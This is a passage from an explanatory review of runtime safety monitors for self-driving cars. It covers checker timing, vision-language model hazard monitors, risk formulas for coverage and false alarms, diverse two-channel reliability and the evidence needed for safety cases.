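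One alternative is a time limit that the program has only a very small, stated probability of exceeding. If a check runs ten times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of being late, it will be late about once every 28 hours of driving. The car needs a fallback for missed deadlines, and Yano and Azumi argue that this fallback must have guaranteed computing time because it has to work when the normal functions are failing. The software can also check its progress partway through a calculation and start the fallback before the deadline passes.

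### Software, driver and remote operator

The next table compares decision times mentioned earlier from Musau and colleagues' racing car, Aniculaesei and Elhajji's traffic-light monitor, Zhang and colleagues' collection of takeover experiments, and the example of a remote agent who studies a scene for 5 seconds.

| Decider | Time to decide | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Distance including braking |
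|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability check | 25 ms | 0.3 m | 16 m |
| Traffic-light monitor | Up to 65 ms | 0.9 m | 17 m |
| Driver, average takeover | 2.7 s | 38 m | 54 m |
| Remote agent | 5.5 s | 76 m | 92 m |

Only the two software checks can stop the car within 30 metres, with 13 or 14 metres left for sensing, detection and actuation. A driver who is already watching the road can take over faster than average, but supervising drivers in Lee and colleagues' simulator still reacted up to a second later than manual drivers. A one-second delay alone would use up those 13 or 14 metres.

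### Keeping the checker on time

A 25-millisecond check helps only if the computer is free to run it. Large neural networks can tie up the processor and memory that a checker needs, and their running times vary widely. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides one chip into two separate domains.

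The "rich" domain runs the neural network under Linux. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and a simple backup controller, and only this domain can command the motors. Each domain has its own processor cores and memory, so a busy network cannot take the monitor's share. They work together as follows:

1. The safe domain reads the sensors and passes the measurements to the rich domain.
2. The network calculates a command and sends it back.
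3. The monitor checks that the command is fresh and that the machine is in a safe state.
4. If both are true, the safe domain carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor can therefore treat a late answer in the same way as a dangerous one.

The team first tested the design on a motorised arm that balances a pendulum upright and needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the full exchange, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest exchange finished only 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline, and 10,000 cycles last only 40 seconds, so a longer run might well include a late command. The monitor's own calculations took less than 4 microseconds, which leaves plenty of time to switch controllers.

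The second test used a small rover whose lidar set a 100-millisecond cycle. More than 99% of messages between the domains made the round trip within 10 microseconds, and all 3,000 measured cycles met the deadline. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle.

These results show that the separation adds very little delay, but a car would be a harder test. Both machines used small networks that ran on ordinary processor cores, whereas driving models need graphics processors or similar hardware, whose timing is less predictable. Nesti and colleagues leave such hardware to future work.

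Putting both domains on one chip also risks a common-cause failure, since a broken chip could stop both the network and its monitor. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes a partial remedy called lockstep, in which two identical cores run the same software with a slight delay between them. A disturbance that hits both cores at once should then cause different errors, which a comparison can reveal. Lockstep does not help if the whole chip loses power, so a car that has to keep driving would still need a second computer.

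### Monitors that use vision-language models

Some hazards depend on what a scene means. A lorry carrying traffic lights, for example, can confuse a detector even if it recognises each light correctly. Vision-language models may understand such scenes, but they take longer to run. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

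Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a model with 7 billion parameters as a monitor that runs once or twice a second alongside the normal driving software. The model takes five frames from five seconds of video and labels them "Normal" or "Anomaly". Without optimisation, it needed about 25 seconds per frame. The team cut this to about half a second on a high-end desktop graphics card, then compared three versions that use different numbers of bits to store each parameter, testing them on clips made for the British driving theory test.

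| Version | Time per answer | Hazards found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 485 ms | 77% | 38% |
| 8-bit | 787 ms | 76% | 38% |
| 4-bit | 436 ms | 11% | 28% |

The 4-bit version was the fastest but missed 59 of the 66 hazards. It had done slightly better than the 8-bit version on still images, so a test on photographs would not have revealed the problem. Even the 16-bit version raised a false alarm on 84 of 180 normal stretches of video. Runwal and colleagues wanted the monitor to find 90% of hazards and to be right in 80% of its flags. No version met either target on video, and they say the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

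The response can also take longer than the time per answer. If a hazard appears just after the model starts on one set of frames, the model can't detect it until it processes the next set, so the 16-bit version might not flag it for 0.97 seconds. To reduce false alarms, Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several flags in a row, each of which would add another half-second. They argue that this kind of hazard develops over seconds. That is reasonable for roadworks, but the time available to respond to the pedestrian would already have run out.

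A driver-alert system in *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) takes about 180 milliseconds per update but updates only once a second. A warning could therefore come nearly 1.2 seconds after the hazard appears, and the driver would still need time to react.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a large vision-language model only during training, to check every tenth frame of simulated driving for risks involving emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses. A small classifier learns from the results. In the car, the classifier works with a second network that predicts how the scene will develop over the next 50 frames, or 5 seconds.

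The classifier took a median of 9.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2,917 milliseconds for a large model accessed over the internet. It found 94% of unsafe frames in familiar kinds of scene, while the large model found 90%. The classifier's overall accuracy was lower, at 90% compared with 94%. In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, it wrongly flagged 8.3% of frames. Hysteresis cut this to just under 1%, or about 18 seconds of false alarms.

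On average, the classifier flagged school-bus hazards 2.8 seconds before the start the team had marked. If that held on real roads, it would leave time for gentle braking. But 72% of the frames in the school-bus clips were unsafe, so a classifier that tended to flag any school bus would also appear to give early warnings. The ordinary driving consisted of routine tasks such as following cars and obeying signals, so a low false-alarm rate there doesn't show that the classifier can ignore a bus that is merely parked.

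### Fast control and slow reasoning

Waymo says vision-language models are "too slow for real-time control" and, on their own, do not locate objects well enough. Its taxis use faster processing and combined sensor data for immediate control, while a vision-language model reasons about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

A language-based model's speed depends partly on how much it writes. The planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) takes 43 milliseconds when it gives no reasons and 102 milliseconds when it writes ten tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is fast enough for some control tasks, but ten tokens leave little room for the kind of reasoning Waymo describes.

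In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) split the work between two networks. A large model updates its representation of the scene every 200 milliseconds. A much smaller network combines that stored representation with the newest camera image and produces a new path every 50 milliseconds. They trained the small network with information of varying age so that it would learn to handle delays in the large model.

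In simulation, an older system that repeated its previous command every other step completed 37% of each route. The newer system completed 94%, but collisions with vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre, so more frequent control did not make the car safe. The two networks needed 32 milliseconds of computing per step, but the full step took 58 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit. The simulator paused until the software finished, but real traffic would keep moving.

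In other designs, the software chooses between a fast and a slow path for each scene. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), the fast path takes 402 milliseconds and the slow one 520, and choosing between them gives an average of 430. The combination also plans more accurately than either path alone, perhaps because a planner that reasons at length about a simple scene can predict risks that aren't there. *ASSCG* (2026) uses a similar choice to cut the average from about 350 to 270 milliseconds. The worst case doesn't improve, because the car still has to wait for the slow path whenever the software chooses it.

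Slow reasoning can also give a monitor something to check. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model writes a short explanation with each trajectory, and *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether the two match. A third of 150 explanations were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Among the other 100, 27% of the trajectories that contradicted their explanation were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched. A mismatch is a useful warning sign, but false alarms were common. The monitor also needs another model to make the comparison, which takes more time.

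A fast check can give slower reasoning more time without interpreting the hazard. If it slows the car to 30 km/h while the pedestrian is still 30 metres away, the remaining 2.9 seconds are enough for the 16-bit version of Runwal and colleagues' monitor to produce a result at least twice.

### When a car can wait

A stopped car, such as the taxi that sent a query about a school bus in Austin, can wait for a careful answer. A moving car can also wait if the problem is far enough ahead. For example, a car at 50 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 metres away has about 12 seconds before it must begin to brake gently at 3 m/s². A remote agent who needs 5.5 seconds could answer in that time if there is no queue.

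Waiting in a live lane is different because the drivers behind have limited time to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 143 metres from 120 km/h. A car that stops just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill may not be visible from that far away.

The danger also grows the longer the car waits. If a vehicle approaches every 5 seconds, about one will arrive in the 5.5 seconds an agent takes to answer, but 60 will arrive during a five-minute queue. On a fast road, the car should therefore ask for help while it can still reach the shoulder, and pull over if the answer doesn't come in time.

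## How much risk does a monitor remove?

A monitor that reacts in time can still miss an error, trigger a fallback that fails or stop the car unnecessarily. An estimate of how much safer the monitor makes the car has to combine all three.

### The remaining risk

Suppose that every dangerous error causes an accident unless something intervenes. With a monitor, the accident rate is then

R = λ(1 − C f) + α h

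Here λ is the number of dangerous errors per hour, C is the monitor's coverage, and f is the chance that the fallback, once triggered, prevents the accident. The monitor also raises α false alarms per hour, each with a chance h of causing an accident. The first term is the rate of accidents that the monitor fails to prevent, and the second is the rate of accidents it causes.

The table is based on hypothetical driving software that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours, or 100 per million hours. It leaves out false alarms and, except in the third row, fallback failures.

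| Monitor | Calculation | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 |
| 99% coverage | 100 × 0.01 | 1 |
| 99% coverage, but the fallback fails 2% of the time | 100 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) | 3 |
| 5% of errors always defeat the monitor, with 99% coverage of the rest | 5 + 95 × 0.01 | 6 |
| 5% of errors always defeat the monitor, with 99.9% coverage of the rest | 5 + 95 × 0.001 | 5.1 |

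The 5% in the last two rows represents common-cause failures, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from both the detector and a monitor that uses the same camera. These failures account for most of the remaining accidents. Reducing the monitor's other misses tenfold would prevent less than one more accident per million hours, while halving the common-cause share would prevent about 2.5.

Engineers can easily overlook that share if they test the monitor by deleting objects from the detector's output in clear scenes. They will measure 99% coverage, because nothing in those scenes impairs the monitor, but its coverage on the road would be 94%.

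### When the monitor is a person

The formula also applies to a human operator, but a person's coverage changes with workload. Suppose a remote operator catches 95% of dangerous errors in quiet periods and 60% in busy periods, which make up 10% of the time. If errors are spread evenly over time, coverage averages 91.5%, and 8.5 accidents per million hours remain. But a power cut can produce strange scenes and long queues of requests at the same time. If half the errors occur in busy periods, coverage falls to 77.5% and 22.5 accidents per million hours remain.

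Too little work also lowers a supervisor's coverage. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that supervisors find it harder to keep a test vehicle safe as its automation matures. If better software cuts dangerous errors from 100 to 10 per million hours, but the supervisor's coverage falls from 95% to 50%, the accident rate stays at five per million hours. Such a large drop in coverage may be realistic, since only 72% of the drivers on the Swedish test track avoided the obstacle after half an hour of apparently reliable automation. Koopman and Osyk conclude that a safety case for road testing must consider the expected failures together with how well people handle failures of that kind and frequency.

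### Why two channels fail together

If a detector and its monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, they will usually both miss the same pedestrian more often than once in a million, the figure given by multiplying the two rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why. Some situations are harder than others, so when one of the two fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one and the other is more likely to fail too.

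Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each channel misses 10% of the pedestrians in those scenes and none elsewhere. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. But both miss the same one in 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than the multiplication suggested. The general formula is

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the channels' average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing in a particular scene. The covariance is positive if the channels tend to find the same scenes hard. To calculate it, engineers would need to know how hard every kind of scene is for both channels, and they usually don't.

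A car's channels may also fail together for reasons other than hard scenes. If the monitor and the detector use the same camera, a dirty lens blocks the view of both. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both lack examples of people lying in the road, as the network in the Volkswagen test did. Engineers can also build the same wrong assumption into both channels, for instance that nobody crosses outside a crosswalk. Separate sensors and training data reduce these shared failures, but a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both camera and lidar.

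A second channel can still be worth having. In the example, the pair misses a tenth as many pedestrians as either channel alone. Airbus aircraft have flown for many years with flight-control software deliberately built in different versions, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in systems built this way. But such a record takes years to accumulate and does not show how much the extra version contributed.

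In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) observed that engineers often dispute the value of running several versions of a program, but not the value of pairing a main program with a checker. Either design can fail in hard scenes.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is justified. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed that it was free of faults, and the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The second system was hard-wired and so simple that someone could plausibly claim its design had no faults at all. The argument runs as follows:

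1. The complex channel, A, fails on a given demand with probability p_A.
2. The simple channel, B, is either perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs, or imperfect. The probability that it is imperfect is q_B.
3. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
4. The system then fails only if B is imperfect and A fails. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and has no bearing on whether A fails on this particular demand. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most p_A × q_B.

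Assessors never know p_A and q_B exactly, and a doubt about one can raise a doubt about the other. If A fails in testing, for example, they may wonder whether the designers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby account for such shared doubts by adding an extra term to the product of p_A and q_B. In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and the extra term is one in 100,000, so the total is two in 100,000. If p_A and q_B both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the extra term would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

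Driving software runs continuously rather than on demand, so its rate of dangerous errors replaces p_A. With 100 errors per million hours and a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the expected accident rate is at most one per million hours, plus any failures caused by shared sensors. A monitor that catches 99% of errors gives the same figure, but in the first case there is a 99% chance that the monitor never misses an error and a 1% chance that every car in the fleet has the same flaw.

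To claim that a monitor is perfect, engineers need a very simple monitor, a precise statement of the safety property it checks, and strong evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the program checks it correctly. A single failure in testing disproves the claim, and the engineers then have to replace the monitor. Learned monitors such as RiskMonitor, which missed 30% of dangerous plans at its most sensitive reported setting, therefore do not qualify. Jackson and colleagues' 32-line lidar monitor is a much better candidate.

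Even a perfect program can fail as a monitor if the property it checks doesn't match the real danger. On American Airlines Flight 903, in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The lidar monitor has a similar weakness, because a thin pole can pass its check for gaps. How well a property matches the danger varies between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, separate from whether the program is perfect.

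*Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel. For autonomous vehicles, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) lists "probably perfect" arguments among the alternatives to expensive testing that will not work as people hope.

### When better driving weakens the monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that a company can get a badly wrong estimate of risk if it improves its driving software but reuses the monitor's old coverage. The company might multiply the new, lower error rate by the share of errors the monitor missed before the change, to avoid testing the whole car again.

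In their simulator, a single end-to-end network drove the car and learned by reward and penalty. The monitor had its own sensor, a lidar, and used no machine learning. It compared two successive scans to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it applied the brakes if the car was too close to stop safely otherwise. The team saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in three steps:

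1. The network drove 2,400 trips without the monitor. These combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.
2. The team replayed each trip exactly, with the monitor running.
3. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The team counted earlier alerts as false alarms, but these did not slow the car.

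Coverage in this experiment is the share of crashes the monitor prevented, so it also depends on whether the braking worked. These results are for the lightest traffic.

| Version | Crashes per 100 km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per 100 km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 76% | 22.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 76% | 12.0 |
| 3 | 66 | 69% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 54 | 72% | 15.1 |
| 5 | 29 | 57% | 12.5 |

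Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 42% less often than version 2. With the monitor, version 5 crashed slightly more often than version 2, at 12.5 crashes per 100 km compared with 12. The monitor prevented 38 crashes per 100 km for version 2 and 16.5 for version 5. The whole improvement was therefore in the kind of crash that the monitor could already prevent.

The effect was larger when the team doubled the number of other vehicles. Version 5 then crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. With the monitor, version 5 crashed more often than version 2 at all four traffic levels, averaging 17.4 crashes per 100 km compared with 15.4. Predicting version 5's crash rate from the coverage measured on version 2 would have given 10.7, 39% too low.

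These numbers don't carry over to real cars. Even version 5 crashed about once every 3.4 km in the lightest traffic, and the experiment used only one kind of network and one monitor. The small difference between versions 2 and 5 in the lightest traffic could be due to chance. In a mature system, further training might reduce both kinds of crash equally, or mainly those that the monitor cannot prevent. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, but don't suggest how common it is. Nobody appears to have replicated or contradicted the result.

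They conclude that a company has to test the software and its monitor together after every change to the learned component, which is expensive for companies that update their software often. They also ask whether training a network on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. It plausibly could, because the network would learn to avoid the errors that the monitor catches.

### What false alarms cost

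In this experiment, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or once every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps per second. A real car that braked hard at each false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. Terrosi and colleagues note that cars have often hit automated test vehicles from behind after hard braking.

Suppose one false alarm in 10,000 leads to such a collision. The next table adds these collisions to the 6 accidents per million hours that remained in the common-cause example.

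| False alarms | Accidents they cause per million hours | Total per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 1 | 7 |
| One per 10 hours | 10 | 16 |
| One per hour | 100 | 106 |

With one false alarm an hour, the car has more accidents than it would with no monitor. Being hit from behind is usually less serious than running over a pedestrian, so a fair comparison must weight accidents by severity. Littlewood and Rushby do this by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by its severity. They argue that engineers need very strong evidence that the monitor won't raise a false alarm if one could cause serious harm, but can accept weaker evidence if the car's response to an alarm is mild.

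A network that drives better can also cause more false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that it might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake.

Suppressing false alarms has its own risks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One still counted as working, though its commands never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. Uber suppressed emergency braking in its test cars for the same reason.

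A car that stops needlessly can also do harm while it is stationary. Koopman (2023), in slides for the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, listed congestion and blocked emergency responders among the harms to the public from automated vehicles. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day and make one needless stop per 100 hours. If each of the 300 daily stops blocks a lane for five minutes, the fleet blocks lanes for a total of 25 hours a day. The harm is hard to count because a patient who waits longer for an ambulance may be miles from the stopped car. Koopman recommended that companies report disruption to emergency services as well as crashes and injuries.

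### Counting safety and availability together

A monitor's score should include both the accidents it prevents and the driving it prevents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety that perfect perception would give minus the safety with the monitor.
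- Availability cost is the progress the system makes without the monitor minus the progress it makes with it.

A monitor's safety gain is the hazard without it minus the residual hazard that remains with it. If false alarms cause more harm than the monitor prevents, the safety gain is negative.

Engineers still have to define safety and progress, and their definitions can change the result completely. In one of the team's simulations, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The team ran it 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing patches in the image. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detected objects stayed consistent between frames, and stopped the car if either check failed. The team then scored the monitor in two ways.

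| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the detector's errors and needlessly rejected 6.5% of frames when evaluated by the first method. When evaluated by the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%.

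Availability fell so far because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 220 frames, so a monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame would stop the car in 89% of runs. A real car could set off again, so the test exaggerates the loss of availability. The test also assumes that the car stops instantly, which makes braking look more effective than it is. The accident figures come from only about eight runs with a crash, and the monitor prevented four of those crashes.

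Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap for a drone that must choose an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they assessed each candidate site separately, but about a third when they assessed where the drone actually landed. If the monitor rejects every site, including safe ones, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is.

The runway monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* rejected roughly three valid images for every error they caught. The measures alone can't determine whether that tradeoff is good, because someone still has to decide how much lost service is acceptable to avoid an accident.

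The risk a monitor removes depends partly on how people travel when the automated car is unavailable. Suppose automated driving has 10 accidents per million hours with monitor X, which takes the car out of service 5% of the time, and 6 with monitor Y, which does so 20% of the time. If passengers make up the lost hours in human-driven cars, which have 50 accidents per million hours, the overall rate is 12 accidents per million hours of travel with X and 14.8 with Y.

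| Monitor | Accidents in the automated car | Accidents in human-driven cars | Total per million hours of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Y | 0.80 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.20 × 50 = 10.0 | 14.8 |

Monitor Y makes the automated car safer, but passengers have fewer accidents overall with monitor X. If they took a train instead, Y would probably be the better choice.

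## What evidence can support a safety case for each approach?

The formulas for remaining risk use numbers such as a monitor's coverage or a fallback's failure rate. A company has to justify these numbers in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof can support much of the case for a checker but not for a human operator, because nobody can prove that a person will brake.

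### How a safety case is built

A safety case has three ingredients, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments, and the argument connects the two. The argument usually forms a tree, in which a top claim depends on sub-claims and the lowest sub-claims depend on evidence. Here is a small branch for a checker that enforces the RSS following distance:

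- Top claim: on dry motorways, the car does not run into the vehicle ahead.
  - A car that keeps the required gap can always stop in time. The evidence is a mathematical proof.
  - The program calculates that gap correctly. The evidence is a proof about the code.
  - Vehicles ahead never brake harder than 8 m/s². The evidence is brake tests and recordings of traffic.
  - The measured distances and speeds are accurate enough. The evidence is sensor tests.

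A critic looks for a way the top claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound. In this branch, one example is the vehicle ahead hitting a stationary lorry. The engineers must then narrow the top claim or add a sub-claim about such crashes.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish validation, which is checking whether the requirements would make the vehicle safe, from verification, which is checking whether the vehicle meets them. Verification involves showing that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the program satisfies the specifications, and that anything extra in the program, such as unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Engineers can in principle verify a system with perfect accuracy, but they cannot validate one perfectly because validation depends on somebody thinking of the hazards. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian did what its pull-over rule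 required, so more verification would not have prevented the dragging.

### A case for each decider

| Decider | Top claim | Main sub-claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based checker | No path it approves leads to a collision of the kinds it covers | The check is sound and the code matches it. Its assumptions hold on the road. A safe fallback is always available. |
| Policy layer | Whatever the signals, it orders a mode that is safe in the circumstances | Its inputs reveal every identified hazard. Its rules are complete and consistent. Each fallback works when ordered. |
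| Human operator or driver | The person makes a safe decision in time, often enough | They can see what they need. Similar people decide well in trials. Their workload stays within the range tested. Operating records agree with the trials. |

Much of the evidence for these sub-claims comes from counting successes. If n independent trials all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

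For a checker, the proof covers only the first sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying the assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the project. Recordings from the road can test some of these assumptions. If a fleet records 100,000 hard stops by vehicles ahead and none exceeds 8 m/s², the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 do, as long as the recordings come from the kinds of road where the car will drive. The recordings would probably not include a vehicle hitting a lorry, which can stop it faster than 8 m/s².

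A program can check the rules of a policy layer for gaps and contradictions, as it could with the 128 combinations in the invented decision table. Rules that are each reasonable can still conflict, and Bloomfield and Rushby give this as one reason for the demise of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1980s. Fallbacks take more work to test. To support a claim that pulling over fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 successful attempts in a row, under conditions like those in which the vehicle will need to pull over. Testing five fallbacks in ten kinds of road and weather would take 15,000 attempts, which is practical in a simulator but expensive on a track.

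Evidence about people is the hardest to gather because a driver can be fully surprised only once, whereas an engineer can replay the same failure to a program a thousand times. Even if none of the 76 drivers on the Swedish test track had hit the obstacle, the trial would have shown only that fewer than about 4% of such drivers crash. Showing that fewer than 1% crash would require 300 drivers, none of whom hit the obstacle. The drivers would also have to resemble the people who buy the car, including those who are old, tired or overconfident.

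Remote operators are easier to test because they answer many questions a day. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the operators' normal work, and 3,000 correct answers in a row would support a claim that their error rate is below one in 1,000. The test would need to include rare scenes, such as a school bus that other cars are passing, and the operators would have to handle their usual number of requests during it.

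### How many failure-free miles?

Companies could avoid all these sub-claims by driving the complete vehicle until its record speaks for itself. For rare events, this takes an enormous distance. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). A company that wants 95% confidence needs that chance to be 5% or less, so

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

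Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate of fatal crashes at a little over 10 per billion miles. The last column below assumes a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026.

| Claimed rate of fatal crashes | Miles needed without one | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per billion miles | 300 million | 1.4 years |
| Below 1 per billion miles | 3 billion | 14 years |
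| Below 0.1 per billion miles | 30 billion | 144 years |

A single fatal crash would raise the first figure to about 470 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the software, roads and weather stay the same.

The row that applies depends on what the public will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then the head of Volkswagen, who said that a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough, because 320 deaths a year in Germany from driverless cars would be a disaster. They conclude that driverless cars should aim to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a hundredfold improvement means 2.5 fatal crashes per billion hours, compared with a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliners.

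For airliners, it would take around 115,000 years of flight to establish that figure by testing alone, so engineers start from strong prior evidence, such as verified designs, that the system has no dangerous faults. Without such evidence, n hours without a failure give roughly even odds of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that with 95% prior confidence that the system is free of faults, the same n hours make another 10n without a failure likely. They also suggest building the claim in stages. If a small first fleet will drive 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and that year's experience then supports a larger fleet.

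The tenfold bonus depends on understanding the system well enough to believe that it has no faults. That level of understanding is plausible for a 32-line lidar monitor, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it is possible for a large neural network.

### Putting the trust in a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby's solution, which they call the dependability perspective, is to trust the learned components as little as possible. They rely instead on a guard, a simple runtime monitor that engineers assure by conventional means. The argument for a self-driving car runs as follows:

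1. Engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and they do not have that for a neural network.
2. A conventional guard can check the network's actions, but nobody can assure a guard that relies on learned perception, however well they have verified its logic.
3. The car therefore needs a backup guard with its own conventional perception. This guard will be crude, and may brake hard for a cardboard box.
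4. A second learned system, with different perception, can act earlier and more gently, for example by changing lanes before the car reaches the box. Its job in the safety case is only to keep the backup's interventions rare, so modest evidence is enough.

Nuclear power stations layer their systems in a similar way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and the safety claim rests on a shutdown system. The limitation system is worth having because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

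Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several backup guards, each for a different set of driving conditions, which they call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, a forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On a fast road, a camera that uses no machine learning could look further ahead and control the car's speed. A separate, assured detector would choose between the guards.

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is weakest on the range of hazards that a conventional guard can handle. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against side-on collisions at junctions. They also cite a classification of human drivers' crashes with 37 categories. Of the designs described earlier, Perception Simplex is the closest to their backup guard, and it covers only obstacles that are stationary or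 moving away. Bloomfield and Rushby call the micro-ODD detector "conceivable" and report no working example. For now, their argument mainly shows what evidence for a car is still missing.

### Letting the record carry the weight

The contrary view is that statistics about the complete vehicle should be the main evidence. A passenger cares whether the car crashes, not which component would have prevented it. Crash records include the effects of interactions that no engineer thought to analyse, and they cover failures of the fallback and mistakes by operators as well as errors by the monitor. Interpreting them also doesn't require understanding a neural network.

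Comparing crash rates works well for events that are common enough to count. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and an automated fleet has two. The fleet's true rate is very probably less than a third of the human rate. Waymo's reported tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes is evidence of this kind, and no proof about a component could replace it. However, 100 million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

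A low average crash rate can also hide a specific danger. Crash statistics would not have revealed that Waymo's taxis were passing stopped school buses, because the company reported no resulting collisions. A conventional guard would not have caught the problem either if the path past the bus was clear.

Whole-vehicle statistics are the best evidence on the overall rate of ordinary crashes, while an assured guard is the best evidence that a vehicle will avoid a rare, severe crash, if the danger can be written as a simple property such as stopping distance. Both give only weak evidence about rare dangers that depend on interpreting the scene, such as a child about to step out from behind a bus. For those, a company has to rely on finding the hazard in advance and on reports of near misses.

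### An assurance case from fuzzy rules

A monitor can help produce evidence as well as raise alarms. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, from May 2025, learns readable rules about the conditions in which a detector fails. It sorts road scenes into groups by weather, road type, time of day and image measurements such as brightness. The groups are fuzzy, meaning a scene can belong partly to a group. Each group has a typical example that an engineer can inspect and a rule that labels the detector reliable or unreliable for scenes in that group.

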